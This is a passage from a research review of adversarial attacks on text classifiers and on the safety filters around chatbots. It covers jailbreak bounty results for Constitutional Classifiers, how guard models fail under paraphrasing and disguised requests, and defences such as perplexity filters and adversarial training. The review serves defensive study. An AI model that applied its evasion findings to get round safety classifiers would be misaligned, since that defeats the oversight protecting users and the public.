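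Both linguists judged a random quarter of the texts. Where both made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. Two people guessing would agree about half the time, so the naturalness results are weak evidence either way. The largest lead, 75.00% on news articles, is based on at most 44 texts.

These percentages measure how often the linguists preferred one attack's rewrite to the other's, not how often a rewrite kept the original meaning. The linguists were told to mark a preference "even if the difference is quite small", so TREPAT could have won every comparison even if every rewrite from both attacks had changed the meaning. For example, one original sentence said that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-Attack gave it six legs and TREPAT gave it eight hooves. TREPAT's version is closer to the original, but it still changes the meaning.

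In a more serious example, from fact-checking, the text gave evidence that the San Francisco 49ers had drafted the American football player Colin Kaepernick, followed by the claim that he starts for that team. TREPAT's rewrite of the evidence left out the team and mentioned the draft twice. A reader might still prefer this to BERT-Attack's version, which changed the team's name to "special francisco 49ers". But in TREPAT's version the evidence no longer connects him with the team, so a classifier that changes its answer may be responding correctly to the missing evidence.

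The linguists' preferences also depend on which attack the rewrites were compared with. This was BERT-Attack or its modified version in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and target, and in the other it was BeamAttack, whose few successes usually had the highest automatic similarity scores. To measure validity, the linguists would have had to label each rewrite separately, mixed with unaltered texts, as Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants did.

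Two other studies suggest that language models can preserve meaning well when an attack requires it. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes an attack that rewords the abstracts of scientific papers to get higher scores from a language model acting as reviewer. People rated the rewritten abstracts from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (the same meaning), and their ratings did not differ significantly between the attack and ordinary paraphrasing. Abstracts rewritten by PAIR, an existing attack in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, averaged less than 1.0. Language models wrote the text in both attacks, so the limits on the search probably affected how well meaning was preserved more than the models' writing ability did.

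The other study, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), compares language models with people. Raters judged how realistically a statement followed from a summary. Rewrites by people averaged 3.15, compared with 3.56 for the original statements, and scored significantly lower than the language model's rewrites. To make the comparison fair, the researchers excluded 70 of the 293 human rewrites and none of the model's. A rewrite can fit a short summary and still have lost details, but human writers clearly aren't a perfect standard.

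### Softened, shortened and invented texts

The attacks with the highest success rates have the weakest evidence that their rewrites keep the original meaning. Struppek and colleagues didn't report how many of their attackers' rewrites reversed the meaning of a hateful post and removed the offence.

*From Insight to Exploit* reports two more problems in the Deceptors' output, besides the softened hate speech and the fragments of spam that Llama-3-70B rated as similar. Rewritten spam messages often had placeholders instead of the original links, phone numbers or email addresses. In the fake-news task, the model sometimes inserted invented scenarios, and the rewritten texts still got high similarity ratings. The researchers give no counts, so readers can't subtract these cases from the success rates.

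How much each failure matters depends on what the label describes. Toxicity is partly a matter of tone, so softening a toxic comment can make "not toxic" the correct label. In one published example, the rewrite removed all the swearing from a comment but kept the accusation that its target was damaging Wikipedia's credibility. The result is still hostile, but probably no longer "severely toxic", the category from which the researchers drew their sample. Whether a political statement is false depends on what it asserts, so a politer tone doesn't affect the correct label, but an invented detail may.

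The researchers offer a partial defence. They found that an open classifier gave a toxicity score of 0.966 to a sentence telling people not to use a certain insult, because the sentence contained the word. If a single word can affect the score that much, removing the word while keeping the hostility could fool the classifier and would count as a valid attack. Only human labels could show how many of the softened texts were still hostile.

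Safety training, which teaches a language model to avoid harmful output, probably contributes to the softening. This would explain the euphemisms in TREPAT's rephrasings, which Przybyła and colleagues link to what other researchers call exaggerated safety. The Deceptor researchers, who used language models to paraphrase attacked texts as a defence, similarly report that the paraphrasing often neutralized hateful intent. They attribute this to the models' ethical training.

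The same training also causes refusals, which lower the success rate. GPT-4 and Llama 2, for example, refused to alter hate speech for Struppek and colleagues. A model that agrees but softens the text can still have many successes, so a high success rate may come from a model whose training kept it from writing the text it was asked for. Struppek and colleagues expected both models to be just as capable once someone had disabled their safeguards, for example by fine-tuning on a few examples, but didn't test this.

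Softening may also come from the attack's instructions. In the Deceptors' published examples, the planning model's instructions were to keep the toxic comment's meaning but remove any aggressive or derogatory language. These goals conflict if the aggression is part of the meaning, and a model without safety training might also soften the comment when following them. Running the same attack with a model before and after safety training would separate the two causes.

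### Can a program check the meaning?

Human checking is slow and expensive, so most attacks use automatic checks of meaning. A threshold on embedding similarity is unreliable, as the Deceptor researchers' tests show. Two sentences with opposite meanings, one about a project's complete success and the other about its complete failure, got a BERTScore of 0.96. A spam rewrite that the researchers considered acceptable scored only 0.83 against its original. Any threshold low enough to accept the rewrite would also treat the two opposite sentences as equivalent.

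Morris and colleagues' strict limits worked mainly because they included a check comparing each original word with its replacement. When the researchers removed that check and kept the 0.98 threshold for whole texts, TextFooler's success rate rose again to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the dataset. Most language-model rewrites can't be checked this way because a paraphrase has no matching pairs of words.

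Many newer attacks use a language model to judge whether the meaning has been preserved. In the Deceptors' main experiments, the same model wrote the text and rated its similarity to the original. Bethany and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the claims and to decide whether the core assertion had survived, though they also ran separate similarity and coherence checks. A model that treats "took a bribe" and "reportedly took a bribe" as equivalent when it writes will probably do the same when it judges.

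Judging equivalence is hard for people too. Researchers usually measure agreement with a kappa statistic, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two judges each call 70 of 100 pairs equivalent. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance.

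*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports almost exactly this level. Two people judged 150 pairs and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.634. The automatic judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, agreed with them at kappas of 0.680 and 0.639. By this measure, the language model was as good a judge as another person, although people disagreed fairly often. Morris and colleagues' workers also disagreed. On average, only about five of the ten chose the most common answer on the five-point scale.

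A judge that does well on a random sample can do much worse on an attack's successes. Suppose 100 rewrites fool the target, but only 30 of them keep the meaning. The judge accepts 90% of the good rewrites and 20% of the bad ones. It classifies 83 of the 100 correctly, yet it accepts 27 good rewrites and 14 bad ones, so about a third of the recorded successes are invalid. An attack that keeps trying until a text passes makes this worse, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake.

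*SPARTA*, an attack on systems that find objects in images from written instructions, gives evidence of this kind of error. The researchers checked 310 pairs of original and rewritten instructions that a judge based on the Qwen3 language model had scored. The judge had wrongly rejected only four of the 100 pairs it scored 3 or 4. Most of its errors were pairs it had wrongly accepted with the top score of 5, and these errors inflate the success rate.

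Requiring several judges to agree should let fewer bad rewrites through. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how consistently language models answer reworded questions, kept a paraphrase in its strictest test only if all the judges accepted it. If two judges each wrongly accept 20% of bad rewrites and their errors are independent, together they accept only 4%. But the study's judges included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, which may well share some errors. Five people also checked about 1,250 pairs, a step that most of the attack studies lack.

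### Correcting a success rate

If people have judged a random sample of an attack's successes, the correction is simple:

valid success rate = reported success rate × share of successes that are valid

Suppose an attack has a reported success rate of 75%, and people find that 60% of its successes kept the original meaning and correct label. The valid success rate is then 0.75 × 0.60 = 45%. Out of 100 attacked texts, the classifier gave 75 a new label, but it may have been right about 30 of them because the rewrite changed their meaning or correct label.

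The precision of the result depends on how many texts people checked. If the 60% came from 50 texts, its margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the valid success rate could be from 35% to 55%. The correction can also be too severe, because the attack stopped working on those 30 texts as soon as it recorded a success. With a stricter check, it might have found valid rewrites for some of them. People also disagree with the labels of some unaltered texts, so a study should include unaltered texts as a control.

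The correction can change a comparison between attacks. In the test of LLM-Attack by Wang, Wang and colleagues, TextFooler had a success rate of 31.4% on short film reviews, compared with 25.5% for LLM-Attack under the same limits. People gave the original label to 78.3% of TextFooler's texts and 89.1% of LLM-Attack's. Multiplying each success rate by the matching share gives 24.6% and 22.7%, so most of TextFooler's lead disappears. The human figures come from a small sample and more than one dataset, so the remaining gap of two points means little. The calculation isn't possible for the Deceptors because nobody has measured what share of their rewrites are valid.

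### When keeping the purpose is enough

An attacker might call this standard too strict, since a spammer only wants people to call a number. The Deceptor paper makes this argument about a text message that asked the recipient to call a company's customer service line. The rewrite was a notice about changes to subscription billing, with the same phone number. The original didn't mention a subscription, and the two texts had an embedding similarity of only 0.29, but the new message may work just as well on its recipient, or better.

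This argument works well for spam, and the correct label for that message is still spam. It is also somewhat convincing for misinformation, because a false claim hedged with "reportedly" may mislead readers as much as the plain version. It is much weaker for hate speech, where the purpose is usually to insult or threaten someone, and a respectful rewrite does neither. A spam message with a placeholder instead of a link also doesn't serve its purpose until someone puts the link back.

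Judging rewrites by their purpose would also change the experiment. A spammer who needs only to keep the purpose has no reason to start from an existing message and can ask a language model for a new one. The experiment should therefore compare the rewrites with new messages that the model writes for the same purpose without feedback from the classifier. If the new messages get through as often, the rewriting loop gives the spammer no advantage. People would still have to judge the results. Moderators could apply the platform's rules to a mixture of rewrites and ordinary posts, and other readers could say what the writer of each message wants them to do or believe.

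## Do these findings carry over to the safety filters around language models?

Fooling one classifier is enough to get a post onto a forum, but it is rarely enough to get harmful instructions out of a chatbot. Companies train the chatbot's model to refuse harmful requests, and many also put separate filters around it. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, call these filters guardrails and define them as external mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions. In a common design, a request goes through three steps:

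1. An input classifier reads the request. If its score is above a threshold, the user gets a standard refusal and the model never receives the request.
2. Otherwise, the model writes an answer or refuses.
3. An output classifier reads the answer, often while the model is still writing it, and cuts it off if the score is too high.

### Differences from a moderation classifier

Someone attacking a forum's filter succeeds once the post appears, but someone attacking a chatbot's filter also needs a useful answer. If a rewrite loses the point of the request, the answer will probably be useless. The hate-speech experiment by Struppek and colleagues corresponds only to step 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a sample of prompts from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's filters and gave them to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% of the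 prompts got a sufficiently detailed harmful answer. The researchers think the rate was low because people had changed the meaning of their questions to avoid the filters.

Disguising a request can also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using difficult science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other.

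The output check is a further obstacle because the attacker can influence the model's answer only through the request, whereas someone attacking a forum's classifier can adjust a post word by word.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a chatbot because very few of its users ask for anything dangerous. Suppose 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but refuses 0.4% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 of the 100 harmful ones and refuse about 4,000 harmless ones, or about 42 false alarms for each harmful request it stopped. Lowering the threshold to catch the other five would add more false alarms.

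The company can also notice repeated attempts. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a weakness. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail in commercial use that its developers retrain in rounds as new threats appear.

It is harder to judge whether a whole conversation is becoming dangerous. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested a simple combination of risk signals on harmful conversations and harmless ones of similar length and topic. At a threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, the method would also have flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

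### The chance of passing every step

Suppose a rewritten request passes the input filter 30% of the time, its answer passes the output filter 20% of the time, and the answer is useful half the time. If the three steps are independent, the chance of getting a useful harmful answer is

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.03

A study of the input filter alone would report a success rate of 30%, but only about 3% of attempts would produce a useful answer. An attacker would need about 33 attempts on average to get one, and the filters would block about 31 of those attempts, giving the company many chances to notice the attack.

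However, the steps are probably not independent, because some requests get past both filters more easily than others. Suppose half the requests are borderline, and pass the input filter 50% of the time and the output filter 35% of the time. The other half are blatant, and pass them 10% and 5% of the time. The averages are still 30% and 20%, but the chance of passing both filters is 9% instead of 6%, and the joint rate rises from 3% to 4.5%.

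Usefulness can have the opposite effect, since answers to borderline requests are probably less dangerous. If 30% of the answers to borderline requests and 70% of the answers to blatant ones are useful, the average is still 50%, but the joint rate falls to 2.8%.

How often the model itself refuses also depends on how much the filter has already blocked. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the filter's refusals and the model's separately. They could tell them apart because the filter replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. For every 100 disguised requests, the filter blocked 28 to 30 and the model refused another 34 to 44. The researchers then let the filter read the original, undisguised requests, which a real filter could not do. It blocked 98, and the model refused about one. The model refused fewer requests because the filter had already blocked almost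 all of them, not because the model had become less cautious.

Multiplying the rates is safe if researchers measure each one only on the requests that passed the earlier steps. Sharma and colleagues' sample of prompts allows this. With the model's ordinary safety training and no filters, about 14% of the prompts succeeded. Adding the input filter reduced this to 2%, stopping about six out of seven of those prompts. Adding the output filter reduced it to 0.5%, stopping three-quarters of the rest. To find out whether the two filters' errors are independent, the researchers would also need the success rate with only the output filter.

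### Training a filter on successful attacks

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a filter becomes harder to fool when its developers train it on texts that have fooled it. They chose a harmless task in which a language model continued short stories and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The classifier was a relative of BERT with 304 million parameters.

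The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 story excerpts that people had labelled. They then attacked and retrained it in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote passages with injuries that the classifier scored as safe.
- GPT-3 paraphrased those passages, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier accepted.
- Contractors rewrote passages with the help of a tool. It highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements, sorted by how much each would lower it.

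The tool did much of what an automatic word-substitution attack does, but a person decided whether the passage still described an injury. That judgement was needed because labellers found injuries in only 21% of the GPT-3 paraphrases used for training, which means the classifier had been right to accept most of them.

After all three rounds of training, the average time contractors needed to find a new passage that fooled the classifier had risen from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The training helped, but one person could still find a failure in less than an hour. The contractors' later examples were often borderline, though the researchers found more serious ones when they attacked the classifier themselves.

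A test on ordinary passages would not have shown the improvement, because the classifier missed two of 2,447 passages with injuries both before and after the adversarial training. It missed so few because the threshold was very strict, which also made the final classifier reject 24.5% of harmless passages. This did little harm in the experiment, since the language model could write another continuation and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, but a chatbot company can't refuse a quarter of its users' harmless requests.

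### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained its filters on examples written by language models. The developers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes allowed and forbidden content. For example, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model writes allowed and forbidden requests and answers. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples, add versions in the style of known attacks, and train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

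The tests concentrated on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it answers a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for nearly every question on a subject. A dangerous project usually needs many answers. If a project needed ten, and each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of getting all ten would be only 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the chance of success doesn't fall this way as questions are added, because the same strategy works for nearly every question.

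Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody submitted a single jailbreak that answered all ten questions.

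The prototype was impractical, however, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The developers then built a cheaper version with a different constitution and tested it on automatically generated attacks. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

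The results of the long human test therefore do not apply to the version that needs less computing power. In a public demonstration in February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system for blocking chemical-weapons information. Anthropic reports that nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The attackers had immediate feedback from an automatic grader, and Anthropic didn't change the classifiers during the test, so a real attacker would probably have had a harder time.

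### One classifier for the request and the answer

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. An answer can look harmless by itself but be clearly harmful as a reply to a particular question. Reading both took more compute, so they added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Many false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because it doesn't refuse anything.

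In the final version, a linear probe does the first screening. While a language model writes, it calculates long lists of numbers called activations. The probe uses them to estimate the probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The activations already exist, so the probe needs very little computation. In the researchers' example, it needs about 1/20,000 as much per token as a small separate classifier.

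The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. On past attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. A request that fools the probe is therefore less likely to fool the classifier too, and vice versa.

The table compares the systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions.

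| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Per 1,000 queries | Relative added compute | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

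The clearest improvement is the reduction in added compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1%. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the later study, and measured against that rate, the drop was about a third. At 0.05%, a million requests would produce at most 500 false alarms, compared with 4,000 in the earlier example.

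The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one, testers would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 12% of the time. They found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries across the three newer systems, which is better evidence that reading the request and answer together helps. However, the systems protected different Claude models, and the bounties and questions changed during the study.

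Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, although experts working outside the bounty programme had found some for the earlier two-stage system. Anthropic designed and graded these tests itself, so the results are not independent, even though outsiders carried out many of the attacks.

### Tests of open guard models

Anyone can download and test an open guard model, a language model trained to act as a safety filter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, of which 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, though the gap was only 6.5 percentage points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

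Young suggests that the models may have trained on the published prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, since many presented a harmful request as research or business. Nearly all of them were harmful, so a model that rarely flags anything would do badly on them. For example, the Llama Guard models tested accepted 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

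Young set the new prompts in advance and did not revise them after seeing a model's answers. An attacker who revised them would probably succeed more often. Two of the models also sometimes answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, which an ordinary classifier can't do.

A smaller guard model can outperform a larger one. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison by the developers of a competing guard, reports higher accuracy scores for a Qwen3Guard model with 0.6 billion parameters than for Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion. The developers had an interest in ranking their own model highly, but less obvious reason to favor one rival over another.

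Ordinary paraphrasing can also change a guard model's decision. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model reword chatbot answers and keep the versions it judged equivalent. They then measured how often at least one paraphrase changed the guard's label. In one example, a guard gave one polite refusal a safety score of 0.98 and another a score of 0.41, which counted as unsafe.

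Paraphrasing changed the label of fewer than 1% of the answers that the six guards had confidently labelled safe, but 36% to 75% of those they had confidently labelled unsafe. Some of these percentages may come from very few answers. The test also counts an answer if any of its paraphrases changes the label, so if each answer had ten paraphrases, each with a 7% chance of changing the label, about half the answers would count. The same small model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so some may be safer than the original answers.

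The result still suggests that guard models share the sensitivity to wording found in small text classifiers. But Pinneri and Louizos paraphrased the answers directly, which an attacker using a chatbot can't do. The attacker would have to get the chatbot to produce the safer-looking wording itself, and the answer would still have to be useful.

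## Which defences make a text classifier harder to attack?

A classifier's developer can check each text for signs of tampering, reword every text before classifying it, or train the classifier on known attacks. The company that runs the classifier can also limit what outsiders learn from it. Most of these defences work better against typos and swapped words than against fluent rewrites, and researchers often test them without letting the attacker adapt.

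### Looking for unnatural text

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the text has N tokens, and the model gives token t_i the probability p(t_i) after reading the tokens before it, the perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log p(t_i))

A text's perplexity is higher when a language model assigns its tokens lower probabilities. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Typos and badly chosen synonyms are improbable, so they raise the perplexity. A developer can measure the perplexity of ordinary texts, choose a threshold that few of them exceed, and reject any text above that threshold.

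*From Insight to Exploit* tested this defence on the successful rewrites from Dynamic Deceptor and Static Deceptor, with a threshold that flagged at most 1% of unaltered texts. The defence missed 91% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites and 77% to 100% of Static Deceptor's, depending on the task and model. Measuring perplexity over short stretches of text should expose a single odd phrase, but it missed at least 97.8% of the rewrites, close to the 99% that would be missed by flagging 1% of texts at random. Most of the datasets had only about 100 texts, so one unusual text could determine the threshold, but a better threshold would probably not change the result much.

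Perplexity filters work poorly against language models because the models write by choosing probable words. Bethany and colleagues found that political claims had an average perplexity of 207 before their attack, while the successful rewrites averaged 73 to 111. A threshold low enough to catch a typical rewrite would also reject a typical original. A filter that instead flagged unusually low perplexity would be detecting machine-written text. It would flag honest people who had polished a post with a chatbot, and attackers can train a model to evade such detectors, as in StealthRL.

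The Deceptor researchers also prompted a language model to look for subtle changes meant to manipulate a classifier. The model missed 95% to 100% of Dynamic Deceptor's rewrites and wrongly flagged 6% to 31% of unaltered texts. For toxic comments with GPT-4o, the percentages correspond to flagging 3 of 73 rewrites and 19 of 73 unaltered comments, so a flagged comment was more likely to be an original than a rewrite.

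The model may have confused harmful content with manipulated content. The unaltered texts were probably the original spam, insults and false claims, so false alarms on harmless posts could be rarer. A related test supports this explanation. When the researchers used an older prompt that in effect asked whether a text was safe to pass to a chatbot, the model wrongly flagged 35% to 92% of texts from four of these datasets but no film reviews. With a simpler prompt that asked only about injected commands, it caught every prompt injection with no false alarms. Reworded advertisements are probably harder to detect than injected commands because they still read like ordinary text messages.

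Training a detector on examples of attacks can help it catch small edits. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) uses the stability of a text's embedding and the importance of its words to detect whether the text has been altered. The method remained effective in most tests on datasets and attacks it had not been trained on, but training on a weak attack gave limited protection against a stronger one. The attacks were TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which all edit individual words or letters, so the results may not apply to rewritten sentences.

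### Rewording the text before classifying it

A developer can also have a language model paraphrase every text before passing it to the classifier. This may break attacks that depend on exact wording. *From Insight to Exploit* had GPT-4o paraphrase the Deceptors' successful rewrites. The table gives the share of these paraphrases that the target labelled correctly.

| Task | Dynamic, GPT-4o | Dynamic, Llama-3-70B | Static, GPT-4o | Static, Llama-3-70B |
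|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 21.57% | 16.39% | 40.00% | 21.12% |
| Other spam | 25.19% | 18.68% | 26.98% | 14.29% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 2.20% | 1.14% | 3.53% | 0.00% |
| Toxic comments | 1.37% | 4.50% | 7.89% | 1.67% |
| False political statements | 10.00% | 1.45% | 1.89% | 0.00% |

Paraphrasing undid only about 1% to 25% of Dynamic Deceptor's successes. Even with the best result, on the larger spam dataset with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate would fall only from 47% to about 35%.

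The defence did worst on hateful and toxic texts, where the paraphrasing model tended to soften the wording further. A paraphrase also can't restore an insult that the attack has removed, so the classifier may have been right to accept some of the texts counted as failures of the defence. The paraphraser could also soften an ordinary hateful post enough for the classifier to accept it, even if the person who wrote it wasn't trying to fool the classifier.

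Bethany and colleagues' attack made claims longer, vaguer and harder to read, so their defence had GPT-4o simplify each claim before the fact-checking system received it. They told GPT-4o to keep the exact meaning and remove needless complexity and ambiguous qualifiers. The table gives the attack success rates.

| System | Without simplification | With simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
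| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65.18% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 48.50% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 47.73% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 39.93% |

Simplifying the text roughly halved the attack's success on Verifact and Perplexity and reduced it even more on ICL. ClaimBuster remained easy to fool because it matches words against a database, and a simplified rewrite may still use different words from the matching entry.

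The instruction to remove qualifiers could introduce errors, however. If the simplifier drops a word such as "reportedly", the system will judge a different claim. Bethany and colleagues don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims. The defence also adds a call to a large language model for every text, including harmless ones.

### Giving the attacker a chance to respond

An adaptive attack is one that the researchers design or run again with the defence in place. Let f be the classifier and D the program that paraphrases or simplifies a text. Most tests of D take a text x′ that the attacker found while attacking f alone, and check whether f(D(x′)) is now correct. A real attacker would instead search for a text x″ with

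f(D(x″)) ≠ y

where y is the correct label. With decision-only access, the attacker can run the same attack on the defended system without even knowing that D exists.

In the paraphrasing test on the Deceptors, the researchers paraphrased finished rewrites and gave the attack no further attempts, so the test was not adaptive. Bethany and colleagues appear to have done the same with simplification. Their readability scores for the texts before simplification are identical to those of the original successful rewrites, and they don't describe a second attack.

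An attacker who tries several rewrites could succeed considerably more often. On ICL, about 35% of the successful rewrites still worked after simplification. If an attacker writes three versions of a claim that each fool the undefended system, and each has an independent 35% chance of surviving simplification, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%. The three versions would probably tend to fail together, which would lower that chance, but 10.57% still likely understates what a persistent attacker could do.

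The number of attempts also matters. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested models that rank search results or grade chatbot answers. Their search could try 256 altered texts per step for up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in all, and they found that models can look misleadingly robust when the attack is allowed fewer attempts. A test with ten queries is useful to a platform that wants to know what one account could achieve, but it can't show that the classifier would withstand someone who has a copy of it, or a good surrogate, and can search for as long as they like.

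### Training on rewritten texts

In adversarial training, developers add altered texts with their correct labels to the training data. *MANTIS* (2026) applies this to fake-news detection. For each article, GPT-5-mini writes six versions that should keep the factual claims but change the presentation. Two change the writing style (mainstream newspaper or tabloid), two change the emotional tone (neutral or intense), and two change the aim (informing readers or attracting attention).

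At each training step, the program finds the version that the detector currently handles worst and trains on it together with the original. It minimises

λ · loss(x) + (1 − λ) · max_v loss(v)

where x is the original article, v ranges over its six rewrites, and λ sets the weight on the original, which was 0.714 or 0.75. If the detector gives five rewrites of a fake article a 95% probability of being fake and the sixth only 60%, it trains on the sixth.

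The researchers tested the detector, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, on political news from PolitiFact and entertainment news from GossipCop. The table gives its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that weights real and fake news equally, on unaltered articles. It also gives the share of correctly classified articles for which at least one of three rewrites changed the detector's answer.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | F1, PolitiFact | Changed by a rewrite, PolitiFact | F1, GossipCop | Changed by a rewrite, GossipCop |
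|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 70.93% | 46.15% | 52.62% | 34.92% |
| Trained on originals only | 93.01% | 11.84% | 77.73% | 9.13% |
| Trained on originals and random rewrites | 92.55% | 9.83% | 76.92% | 8.95% |
| Trained on originals and worst rewrites | 93.53% | 7.51% | 78.59% | 5.06% |

Most of the improvement over the prompted model came from ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the worst rewrites to the training data lowered the failure rate by about four more points on each dataset, without hurting performance on unaltered news. The choice of rewrite mattered on GossipCop, where random rewrites hardly helped. The GossipCop results are more reliable because that test used 1,584 articles, while the PolitiFact test used only 90. Two people checked 60 of the rewrites across three datasets and agreed that 58 had kept the factual claims, which is a better validity check than most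 attack studies make.

The protection was weaker against kinds of rewrites that the detector had not trained on. In four sets of PolitiFact articles from an earlier study, fake news imitates reliable publishers and real news imitates unreliable ones. The detector's accuracy was 82.20% to 88.85% on these sets, compared with 93.71% on the originals. An earlier defence called AdSent, which trains against changes of sentiment, did better on two of the four sets. The comparison leaves out the version of Llama trained only on originals, so it can't show how much the adversarial training helped. No attacker revised any of the rewrites after seeing the detector's answers.

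Adversarial training can also make a classifier less accurate on unaltered text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga retrained toxicity classifiers on three unaltered comments for every one altered by word substitution. On Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people, BERT's accuracy on attacked comments rose from zero to 65.81%, but its accuracy on unaltered comments fell from 94.88% to 88.74%, and RoBERTa's fell from 94.45% to 83.56%. Only 7.9% of the comments in this test were toxic, so a program that accepted every comment would have scored 92.1%. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements, the same training did not lower accuracy on unaltered text, and it raised accuracy on attacked text to 45.31% for BERT and 58.89% for RoBERTa.

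The Jigsaw gain is also hard to interpret because most of the successful attacks made harmless comments look toxic, which doesn't help anyone evade moderation. The attack succeeded on 5,026 comments against BERT, but the test set contained only 583 toxic ones, so at least 88% of those comments were harmless.

The researchers' preferred defence for Jigsaw needs no retraining. They found the attention heads (small components that relate words to each other) that contributed most to the errors and switched off the worst two. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked comments to 73.14% and lowered its accuracy on unattacked comments by only 0.56 percentage points. But the loss grew with the share of toxic comments, from 1.67 points when 10% were toxic to 36.88 points when 90% were. Switching off the heads apparently made the classifier miss toxic comments, which barely lowers accuracy when nearly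 all the test comments are harmless.

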